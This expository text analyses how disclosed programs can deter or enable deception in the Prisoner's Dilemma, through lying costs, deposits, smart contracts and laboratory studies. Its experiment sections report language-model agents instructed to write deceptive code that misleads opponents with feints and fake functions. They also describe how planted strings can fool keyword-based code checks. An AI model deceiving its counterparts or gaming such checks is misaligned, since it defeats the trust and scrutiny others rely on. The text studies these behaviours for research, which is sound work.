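Szolnoki and Perc charge the fee in every encounter, but a program's owner can often reuse a decoy. If a decoy costs 50 to build and gains 1 per use, the gains cover the cost after 50 uses. Building one may also cost very little, since the owner only has to copy a cooperative text that somebody else has published. Deterring deception will therefore usually require a further cost, such as a penalty.

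### Why the cost must fall on deceivers

Suppose everyone who discloses a program has to pay c, whether or not they run it. An honest player then gets 5 − c and a deceiver gets 6 − c, so deception still yields 1 more. If c is above 4, honest players prefer to disclose nothing and accept mutual defection. A registration fee or a demanding format for the code has this defect if it burdens honest and deceptive owners equally.

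In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) identified the general condition under which employers who can't see applicants' productivity can infer it from their education: education must cost good applicants less than poor ones. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2, and y units of education cost the first group y and the second group y/2. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least 1.5 units produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and pay them accordingly. A less productive worker would net 0.5 with the education and gets 1 without it, while a more productive worker nets 1.25 with it and would get 1 without it. Only the more productive workers get educated, which confirms the employers' belief. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works the same way. If education cost both groups y, a requirement below 1 would attract everyone and a requirement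 above 1 would attract nobody.

For programs, the condition requires something that is easy for an honest owner to supply but hard for a deceiver. Detailed logs might qualify, because an honest owner's program produces them as it runs, while a deceiver has to invent logs that fit the decoy.

Spence's productive workers still spend money on education, and this can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equal in size and nobody gets educated, every worker earns 1.5, which is more than either group nets when education separates them. A cost that falls only on lies avoids this waste. Biologists have had a similar debate about the handicap principle, which holds that honest signals must be costly to produce. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed cost-free honest equilibria for two standard models of animal signaling,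 even though the animals' interests conflicted. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, write that the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* reports that even the peacock's train, the best-known example of a handicap, doesn't seem to hinder movement. It also warns that a population may never reach an honest equilibrium even if one exists.

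### Slight and complete misrepresentation

The cost of disclosing a false program may depend on how much it differs from the running program. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased sender. The cost might come from audits, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. It is lowest for the truth and rises faster as the lie grows.

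Suppose a program keeps its promises at a rate that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A reader wants to rely on the program exactly as much as its true rate warrants, and the owner wants the reader to rely on it 25 percentage points more. Each loses the square of the difference between the reader's actual reliance and the level they prefer. The owner also loses k times the square of the difference between the rate implied by the disclosed code and the true rate. If k were zero, the reader would learn nothing from the disclosure. The table applies Kartik's formulas to three positive values of k.

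| Lying cost (k) | True rate behind a claim of 50% | Programs that claim 100% | Average true rate behind a claim of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | All above 28% | 64% |
| 1 | 28% | All above 66% | 83% |
| 4 | 44% | All above 90% | 95% |

When k is 1, the owner of a program that keeps 28% of its promises discloses code that implies 50%. Readers expect this exaggeration and correctly infer 28%. The owner pays for the exaggeration without fooling anyone, but telling the truth would be worse, because readers would then infer 11%. Owners of better programs also exaggerate, and those whose programs keep more than 66% of their promises all claim 100%, the highest possible claim. Readers therefore treat a perfect program as an 83% one.

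Kartik proves that some bunching at the top remains however costly lying is, provided the truth is the least costly claim for the best type. The bunching shrinks as lying becomes more costly. In an extension, senders who all want to look as good as possible can also stay silent at no cost. They gain nothing from silence in the equilibria Kartik constructs, because receivers assume the worst about silent senders.

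de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested this kind of communication in the laboratory, letting senders use free messages, burn money to support them, or both. Senders preferred free messages, and those with the best news began to burn money only as interests diverged. Kartik's model fitted the results best.

Kartik's results suggest that readers could learn something from code that is somewhat costly to misrepresent, as long as they discount it. But the results apply poorly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Kartik's model a small lie brings a small gain, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma a one-line exception hidden from the disclosed text can turn cooperation into defection and bring the whole gain of 1. If the cost depends on how much the disclosed text differs from the real code, such a decoy costs almost nothing. The condition c ≥ T − R therefore has to hold for the lowest-cost decoy that changes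 the action.

### Deposits forfeited after play

A deposit can impose a cost that doesn't depend on how much work it takes to build a decoy. The following derivation is new. Before playing, each player locks up a deposit F. Afterwards, an examiner investigates what each player ran, flagging a decoy with probability q and an honest program with probability p. A flagged player forfeits F.

If the other player is honest, honesty earns R − pF on average and a decoy earns T − qF. Honesty is at least as good if

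F ≥ (T − R)/(q − p).

Honest players must also be willing to take part. If the alternative is mutual defection without deposits, they need R − pF ≥ P, or

F ≤ (R − P)/p.

With the payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0, suppose the examiner flags 25% of decoys and 5% of honest programs. The deposit must then be at least 1/0.20 = 5 and at most 4/0.05 = 80. With a deposit of 5, honesty and deception both earn 4.75. With a deposit of 20, honesty earns 4 and deception earns 1. Because honest players sometimes lose their deposits to false alarms, the best deposit is one just large enough to deter deception.

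Sometimes no deposit meets both conditions. If the examiner flags 24% of decoys and 20% of honest programs, deterrence requires a deposit of at least 25, but honest players will not risk more than 20. A suitable deposit exists only if

q/p ≥ (T − P)/(R − P),

which is 1.25 here. The examiner must be at least 1.25 times as likely to flag a decoy as an honest program. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio must be at least 2.

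A deposit can therefore deter deception even when the detection rate is low, provided false alarms are rarer still. If an examiner catches only 1% of decoys and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest programs, a deposit of about 111 is enough, and each honest player loses 0.11 on average. Any cost of building the decoy lowers the required deposit, because c is subtracted from T − R. With 25% detection and 5% false alarms, a decoy that costs 0.4 to build reduces the minimum deposit from 5 to 3.

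These figures assume that forfeited money is lost to both players. If it goes to the other player instead, two honest players gain as much from each other's false alarms as they lose from their own, so each averages 5. The minimum deposit stays the same, but each player profits when the other is flagged, so neither should have any influence over the examiner.

### Checking before or after play

A check before play works differently, because the other player can respond to an alarm by defecting. A caught deceiver then gets 1 instead of 6, even without a fine. Pawlick and colleagues distinguish Kartik's model, where lies are costly but undetectable, from their own, where lies cost nothing but may be detected. A deposit penalizes the deceiver if the lie is detected.

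With a 25% detection rate and 5% false alarms, a check before play is just accurate enough to deter deception without a deposit, since an honest player earns 4.8 and a deceptive one 4.75. If the detection rate falls to 15%, the check no longer deters deception by itself. A check after play with the same accuracy can still deter it if the deposit is at least 10. If an alarm before play triggers both defection and the loss of the deposit, a deposit of 4.5 is enough.

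An early check also protects the victim, who gets 1 by defecting against a detected decoy. If the examiner finds the decoy only afterwards, the victim has already received 0 and recovers something only if compensated from the deposit.

Waiting until after play gives Column better evidence. Column then knows whether Row cooperated, and anyone can run Row's disclosed program with Column's program as input to see what Row should have done. If the disclosed program never randomizes and its output differs from Row's actual move, Row must have run something else or interfered with the output. Either way, Row broke the commitment, and nobody has to inspect the running program to show it. This check is less reliable if the disclosed program randomizes or reads private data that Row can misreport. Also, although Column may know that Row defected, a third party may have only Column's word for it.

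### Collateral in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Anyone can read its code, and it can hold money and release it only under the conditions in that code. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, use one to hold deposits for a game that the contract itself can't observe. Their protocol has five steps:

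1. Each player locks a deposit in the contract.
2. The contract publicly draws a pair of recommended actions from a distribution agreed beforehand.
3. The players choose their actions outside the contract.
4. Each player reports whether the other followed the recommendation. They report simultaneously.
5. The contract burns the deposit of any player whom the other has reported, and returns the rest.

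Each deposit equals the player's highest possible payoff in the game, minus the lowest payoff that a recommendation could give that player, plus 1. If the contract always recommends mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deposit is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. A player who defects and loses the deposit ends up with 4 instead of the 5 from cooperating.

Hubáček and Yeo prove that in any two-player game, following the recommendation and reporting honestly is an equilibrium at every stage of the protocol if the contract recommends only Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The players also have no reason to renegotiate together. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto optimal, so collateral can sustain it, whereas a mediator's advice cannot.

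The equilibrium depends on reports that the contract can't check. A player's report affects only the other player's deposit, so the player does equally well by lying or reporting honestly. If both players always confirm, whatever happened, the deposits deter nothing, and defecting and then confirming is also an equilibrium. Paying players for accusations would give them a reason to make false ones. Hubáček and Yeo point out that burning both deposits after any accusation would fail too, because a victim would stay silent to save their own money.

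Control over the other player's deposit also invites extortion. After play, Row could threaten to report Column falsely unless Column pays. Column has little reason to pay if Row might take the money and burn the deposit anyway, but Row can make the threat credible with another smart contract, which locks up Row's own money and returns it only if Row keeps its side of the bargain. Column can respond with a similar counter-threat, and Hubáček and Yeo show that extortion then fails if Row has no more money than Column. They conclude that their protocol is safe from such contracts in a game played once if every recommended outcome gives the players equal payoffs, as mutual cooperation does. An arrangement that sometimes lets one player exploit the other doesn't meet this condition. The result also assumes that players start with only enough money for their deposits and can go to court.

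A smart contract can enforce payments because the money exists as ledger entries that the contract controls. A program on its owner's server is outside the ledger, so the contract can use only what people submit about it. If the game consists entirely of transfers on the blockchain, the contract can act as Tennenholtz's trusted host by running both submitted programs and making the transfers itself. Otherwise somebody has to report what happened, as in trades of physical goods. Hubáček and Yeo cite an earlier analysis that found smart contracts can't secure such trades unless someone trusted attests to what each side did.

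### Limits of penalties

An examiner who can't distinguish a decoy from honest code flags both at the same rate. No deposit deters that decoy, because a larger deposit hurts honest players just as much. The result therefore depends on reliable records of what ran and on someone both sides trust to interpret them.

The required deposit also grows with the stakes. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a thousand times larger, the minimum rises from 5 to 5,000. If a player shows the same decoy to 100 others at once and a single examination covers all the games, the deposit has to outweigh the combined gains from all 100. Honest players also lose the use of their money while it is deposited, just as deceivers do.

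Large one-time gains are especially hard to deter. In the earlier example of Alice's savings, the company gets $25,000 by managing her money honestly and $150,000 by stealing it. Suppose that an examiner flags 25% of thefts and 5% of honest outcomes. Deterring theft requires a deposit of at least $625,000, but an honest company would refuse to risk more than $500,000. For any deposit to work, the examiner would have to be at least six times as likely to flag a theft as an honest outcome, and here it is only five times as likely. False alarms are a danger here because the thief pretends that the AI has malfunctioned, and honest systems sometimes do malfunction.

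A fine collected afterwards is weaker than a deposit, because a deceiver may disappear, run out of money or return under a new name. Suppose that honest players always stay and pay, while a fraction e of deceivers escape. The minimum fine becomes

(T − R)/((1 − e)q − p).

With q at 25% and p at 5%, the minimum fine rises from 5 to about 13 if half of deceivers escape. If four in five escape, no fine works, because a deceiver is then no more likely to pay than an honest player. Locking up the money in advance prevents escape only until the money is released. An owner who knows the release date can run the disclosed program until then and switch to another the next day.

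## Experiments with programs and language models that read each other's code

Proofs and theoretical models describe players who always find the best program, but people and language models may not. Researchers have run several experiments in which people or language models write programs that read each other's code. In each experiment, the code a player showed was also the code that ran, so players could deceive only by writing code that others would misread. The results are therefore more informative about obscure code than about decoys.

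### A tournament of visible programs

In 2013, a member of the online forum LessWrong ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. It drew 21 entries (Mennen, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, 2013). Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme, which played a single round against each of the others and had ten seconds to choose its action. The published scores fit payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The highest total won half a bitcoin.

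The rules left little use for the identical-code program. Each person could submit only one program, entrants could not copy each other's code, and no program played against itself, so two identical programs were unlikely to play each other. Entrants instead had to write programs that could respond to unfamiliar code, and many of these programs simulated the opponent. The example program in the rules simulated the opponent playing against a program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent did.

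The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner defected with 80% probability, and the next two with 50%. Their success was partly luck. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 despite behaving identically, and the ranking changed when one participant reran the tournament 100 times.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
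|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Simulated the opponent, but in practice always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three unconditional cooperators | Always cooperated | 24–28 | 26.1 |

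The two programs with the best averages examined their opponents, so reading code had some value. But they hardly ever used what they learned to cooperate, and their opponents didn't punish them much for defecting. selbram's program defected against all 20 opponents and scored 34. Mutual defection with everyone would have earned 20, and each opponent that cooperated added 2, so seven must have cooperated. According to a participant who checked, all but two of them would also have cooperated with a plain program that always defects.

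One of these was SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which finished last. It chose its action by searching the opponent's text for certain words. It cooperated with selbram's program because that text contained "quine", the term for a program that reproduces its own source code. It would also have cooperated with a plain defector, which contains none of the words "quine", "eval" or "thread". The search failed, but selbram probably didn't plant the word to fool it, since the program really did check whether opponents could reproduce their own code. It would have been easy to plant a phrase to pass such a search, as Oesterheld recalled the winner of another tournament doing.

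Simulation also caused problems. A simulated coin toss does not predict the real one, so a program that simulates a fair coin-tosser once and copies the result averages 1.5 points against it, whereas defecting would average 2. One entry crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran simulations. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it more than once would run out of time and get 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. This gained Quinn no points but lowered a rival's score, which mattered in a contest with one prize.

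Participants also thought that the most ambitious entrants had prepared to face each other, but much of the field consisted of very simple programs. This limits how far the result generalizes. The tournament shows that amateurs writing in an unfamiliar language, with one attempt each, failed to read code well enough to cooperate, but it is weaker evidence about skilled readers.

### Language models as readers of code

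Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to determine the correct answers.

To find out whether models relied on helpful names such as "TitForTat", the researchers also prepared two altered versions of each strategy with the same logic. The masked version had meaningless class names and no comments, and the obfuscated version also replaced the names of functions and variables.

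| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The better models scored only a few points lower without the names, so they were mostly following the logic. All the models were worse at predicting strategies that randomize. These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones would presumably score higher.

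The test is easier in one important respect than judging an opponent's program, because nobody wrote the 239 strategies to mislead a reader. The test scrambles names, but it doesn't deliberately hide defections where a reader is unlikely to look. The strategies also respond only to past moves and don't read code, so the test doesn't cover programs whose behavior depends on who is reading them.

### Agents told to deceive

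Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write programs to play against each other. All the agents used Kimi-K2, but some were instructed to maximize their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to consider misleading the opponent. The researchers told the deceptive agents that opponents would see their code, and suggested misleading them through its logic or presentation.

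In each of ten programming rounds, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the history so far, wrote a strategy in English, and turned it into Python code. The two agents' programs then played a ten-round game in which each could read the other's current code. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing, in two games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin was the opponent's color.

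Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation. They were also the only agents to use feints, which are programs that seem designed mainly to mislead, with any frequency. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses. However, GPT-4o read each agent's private English strategy as well as its code, so it could classify a program as a feint because the strategy described a deception, whether or not the code would have fooled anyone.

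One deceptive agent in the Coin Game illustrates the difference. The agent had noticed that its opponent followed a simple, predictable rule. It planned to write a program that would simulate the opponent's next move, and to hide this with a misleading comment and an unused function that looked like a naive strategy. The finished program does simulate the opponent's move, but it contains neither the fake function nor any comments. The instructions for writing code had forbidden comments, which ruled out one of the easiest ways to mislead a reader.

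The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents, which they exploited only moderately. In the Coin Game, the agents told simply to maximize their score did best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results varied by pairing.

The researchers also used these payoffs to simulate populations in which types with above-average scores become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative populations and deceptive populations were both stable, and the starting mix determined which emerged. Deception therefore may not die out, even though its payoffs in individual games are modest.

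It is also unclear how much of the cooperation depended on reading code. Players in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma can reward and punish each other's moves, and the agents soon settled on simple strategies that did this. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first round of programming and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to what they had seen between games, since GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one.

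In a separate experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. In each of ten games, two copies of the model independently wrote programs, which then played 20 rounds against each other. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Accepting similar programs largely avoids the brittleness of requiring identical code, but it risks exploitation. The prompt suggested counting how often the words "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear in the opponent's code, and an exploiter could pass that test by adding a few unused strings.

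### Strategies written in prose

When a language model interprets the players' strategies, they can be written in English instead of code. Glass (2026) ran a tournament of this kind in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either share them equally with the recipient or take everything. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires against that recipient.

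Glass assumes that v units are worth ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing is worth 3.43 to each player, while taking is worth 4.11 to the dictator and nothing to the recipient. Every strategy plays every other in both roles, so each pair in effect plays a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each strategy can keep an extra 0.68 or give the other 3.43. The ratio is about 1 to 5, almost the same as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0.

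Nine strategies took part, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 81 combinations, including each strategy against itself. The top three scores went to strategies that set conditions:

- Mirror (59.1) shares with anyone who would share with it.
- Cooperation coalition (59.0) shares with cooperative strategies, but not with those so generous that they also share with exploiters.
- Chivalry (57.7) treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares.

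Always sharing scored 48.1. Always taking came last with 40.4, because only the unconditional sharer shared with it. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, two conditional strategies designed to support cooperation, take from each other because Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional sharers and Chivalry punishes it for doing so.

The model that decides each case is also a trusted executor, which both interprets the strategy and carries it out. Like Tennenholtz's shared computer, it guarantees that the document others read is the one that determines the dictator's action. Glass notes that players therefore cannot deviate unobserved.

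The guarantee does not cover correct interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 cases and agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counted as too generous. The nine documents state fairly plain rules, so agreement may be lower for documents written to mislead the model.

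The executor also contributes to cooperation when Mirror meets Mirror. Each program should share if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the text, and Claude chose sharing. Proof-based programs reach the same result because of Löb's theorem, but Mirror's result depends on how the model tends to resolve the ambiguity.

Mirror and seven other strategies share with each other. Without the executor, Mirror's owner could publish Mirror and then take from all seven. They would still share, and the owner would gain about 4.7 points.

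### Simulations with partial information

In the tournaments, players could read the full text of each other's strategies. Duclaux and colleagues instead varied how much programs know about each other. They used eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, so a player always earns 1 more by defecting.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
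| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
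| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Defects only if it can prove that the opponent will defect against it |

When each program could identify its opponent exactly, full cooperation was an equilibrium. Every such equilibrium gave DupocBot a probability of at least 1/9. The researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixes, in which successful programs became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation.

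With partial information, a program receives a list of probabilities for the eight programs it might be facing. The true opponent gets the highest probability, and programs that resemble it get more than those that don't. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways. For behavioral signals, they counted how many of the eight opponents two programs would treat differently. For syntactic signals, they counted the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

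The transparency level t is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so

t = 1 − H/3,

where H is the average number of bits still missing after the signal. A signal that always narrowed the field to two equally likely programs would leave one bit missing, for a transparency of 2/3.

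Each program also has a caution level α, and it cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α. The table shows the lowest transparency, to the nearest 0.01, at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
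| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioral signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became an equilibrium at 0.48. Above this threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

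The exact thresholds depend heavily on the design. A program changes its action as soon as a probability passes α, so payoffs jump instead of changing gradually. The true opponent is the most probable candidate at every transparency above zero, so a program that assumed it was facing that candidate would always be right and would need hardly any transparency to cooperate safely. The thresholds therefore show how much information these cautious rules need, which may be far more than cooperation requires. They also assume an answer to an unsettled question about the length of certain proofs. If that answer is wrong, cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

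The more important limitation for unverifiable code is that players can't forge signals. The simulation calculates every signal from the program that will act, so a player who submits DefectBot can't send DupocBot's signal. Transparency in this sense differs from the detection rate q, which would have to be at least 1/3 with these payoffs even without false alarms.

### An experiment with decoys

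None of these four studies let a player show one program and run another. We can work out what would happen with the eight programs if players could do this. The following argument and experimental design are new.

Suppose each player picks one of the eight programs to show and one to run, which gives 64 possible pairs. As in the decoy game, any pair whose running program sometimes cooperates has a look-alike that shows the same text but runs DefectBot. The look-alike earns 1 more whenever the original pair would cooperate. In a population that starts with all 64 pairs, cooperative pairs therefore become rarer relative to their look-alikes until cooperation disappears.

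Running this as a simulation would only confirm the algebra. The behavior of those who write the programs is harder to predict. Language models might disclose honestly even when they gain nothing from it, fail to notice the opportunity to deceive, or keep trusting code after decoys have become common. An experiment could test for these behaviors by having models play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, under five conditions.

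| Condition | What each agent submits | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No code | An action | Mutual defection |
| Bound | One program, which is shown and run | Cooperation is possible |
| Free | One program to show and one to run | Mutual defection |
| Mixed | As in the bound or free condition, assigned at random in known proportions | Bound agents can cooperate if they make up at least 20% |
| Checked | As in the free condition, with an alarm that detects some decoys before play | Cooperation is possible if the alarm is accurate enough |

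Agents would meet a new, anonymous opponent each time. Otherwise they could cooperate by rewarding and punishing past moves, as the Kimi-K2 agents did, and the code might not matter. They would also need a ready-made copy of the identical-code program. Without it, a failure to agree on a text, which was almost inevitable in 2013, could be mistaken for a lack of trust. If bound agents still failed to cooperate, a lack of cooperation among free agents would not be evidence about decoys.

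The instructions should ask agents only to maximize their payoffs and explain neutrally that the program they show may differ from the one they run. Telling agents to deceive would test whether they follow instructions. Researchers could identify decoys by running both of an agent's programs on the texts its opponents showed and comparing the actions, without relying on a judge's opinion. To measure trust, they could replace an opponent's text with an open defector's and see whether the agent's running program changes its action.

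The main comparison is between the free condition and the condition without code. Language models may cooperate in a one-shot game for reasons unrelated to disclosure, so some cooperation among free agents would not refute the prediction. If free agents cooperated more than agents without code, disclosure would have an effect that the theorem rules out in equilibrium. One possible explanation is that copies of the same model act as if their choices will match. Pairing different models would help test this, since the effect should then shrink.

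The experiment would also have to run long enough for deceivers to spread. Suppose that 1% of agents start with a decoy, and that the extra point it earns raises the ratio of deceivers to honest agents by half in each generation. After ten generations, about 63% of agents would still be honest, and deceivers would become a majority only in the twelfth. An experiment with ten rounds of programming, like the one with Kimi-K2, could therefore end while most agents were still honest, even if cooperation would have collapsed in later rounds.

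## Experiments on unenforceable promises between people

Promising to cooperate and then defecting is the verbal equivalent of disclosing decoy code. Psychologists and economists have studied unenforceable promises in the laboratory for decades. If players care only about their own payoffs, promises should not change how they play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but on average people cooperate much more after talking to each other.

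### How much talk changes

Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 on social dilemmas, which are games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, sometimes with more than two players. It found that communication was the strongest and most reliable predictor of cooperation. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperativeness follows a bell curve, a typical participant who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face talk and 0.46 for written messages. The effect was also stronger in larger groups.

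A disclosed program is more like a written message than a conversation, so the smaller figure is more relevant. Some written messages have even less effect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Charness ran in Barcelona, players rarely cooperated, even though they announced cooperation in most of their messages.

Face-to-face talk may work better because it lets people learn about each other. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that it raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 41 of those points (74%) to players judging how cooperative the other person was and acting accordingly, and the other 15 or so to promises that players did not want to break. Talk can also help without any promise. In *Encouraging cooperation*, people who had worked together on an unrelated coordination task with real consequences cooperated more afterwards,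 apparently because the task brought cooperative norms to mind.

### Promises in a trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied written promises in a game between an investor and a manager. If the investor stays out, each gets $5. If the investor enters, the manager can either keep $14 and leave the investor with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays the investor $12 unless it comes up 1. Rolling therefore costs the manager $4 and is worth $10 to the investor on average. Investors never learned what the manager chose, so an investor who got nothing could not tell whether the manager had kept the $14 or rolled a 1.

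A selfish manager never rolls, so an investor who expects the manager to be selfish stays out. In some sessions, one of the players could first write the other any message. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version that paid each player $7 if the investor stayed out, which made entering less attractive.

| Payment if the investor stays out | Who could write | Investor enters | Manager rolls | Both |
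|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | Manager | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | Investor | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Manager | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from managers helped a good deal. Messages from investors, who could ask for a roll but not promise one, made no significant difference, so contact alone does not explain the effect.

Of the managers who promised to roll, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who could write but made no promise. This gap probably overstates the effect of promising, since people who already intend to roll may be more likely to promise to do so. A fairer comparison is between all the managers who could write, of whom 57% rolled, and those in sessions where nobody could write, of whom 34% rolled.

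Investors would have been wrong to ignore the messages. In the $7 version, entering was worth about $8.30 on average after a promise and $1.60 without one.

Managers might have kept their promises because they wanted to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the experiment with a double-blind procedure designed to stop the experimenters from linking choices to people. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results, which suggests that the motive was internal.

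### Guilt or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving others less than those others expected. Let τ be the manager's estimate of how likely the investor thinks a roll is, and γ the manager's sensitivity to guilt. The manager thinks the investor expects 10τ dollars, so keeping the money is worth 14 − 10γτ to the manager, and rolling is worth 10. The manager rolls if

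γτ > 0.4.

If a manager with γ = 0.6 thinks the investor gives a roll a 50% chance, keeping the money is worth 11 to the manager, who keeps it. If a promise raises that estimate to 80%, keeping the money is worth only 9.2, and the manager rolls. On this account, a promise works by changing what the speaker thinks the listener expects.

The rival account is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. A manager who dislikes breaking a promise more than losing $4 would keep a promise to roll, even if the investor had never believed it.

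Charness and Dufwenberg favor guilt aversion, partly because managers who rolled thought that investors expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages from managers, those who rolled guessed that investors, on average, put the chance of a roll at 73%, while those who didn't roll guessed 45%. But this correlation may also arise because people who intend to roll for other reasons assume that others can predict it. Charness and Dufwenberg also point out that poker players lie without guilt, because nobody expects them to tell the truth.

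Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two accounts by giving some players a new partner after they had made their promises. In the experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged short messages in pairs before learning which of them would be the decider. The decider could keep 14 euros, or take 10 and roll a die to determine the other player's payment. Half of the deciders got a new partner before choosing. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched. A new partner who had received a promise from somebody else therefore had as much reason to expect a roll as one who had not been switched, although the decider had promised that person nothing.

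The table covers deciders who had promised to roll.

| Person the decider now faced | How strongly the decider thought this person expected a roll (0 to 1) | Deciders who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had made the promise to | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Deciders kept their own promises and gave almost no weight to other people's. If guilt at disappointing people explained promise keeping, they would have treated the first two groups about equally and the third worse. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. They may still do so to avoid guilt, but the guilt comes more from breaking the promise than from disappointing the other person.

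As readers stopped believing that an owner would run the disclosed program, an owner motivated by guilt aversion would have less reason to run it, because running a different one would no longer let anyone down. An owner who wants to keep promises for their own sake would still run the disclosed program.

### Telling who will defect

Readers would need to rely less on conscience if they could detect lies. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). In their experiment, 99 people talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. The participants predicted each other's choices better than chance.

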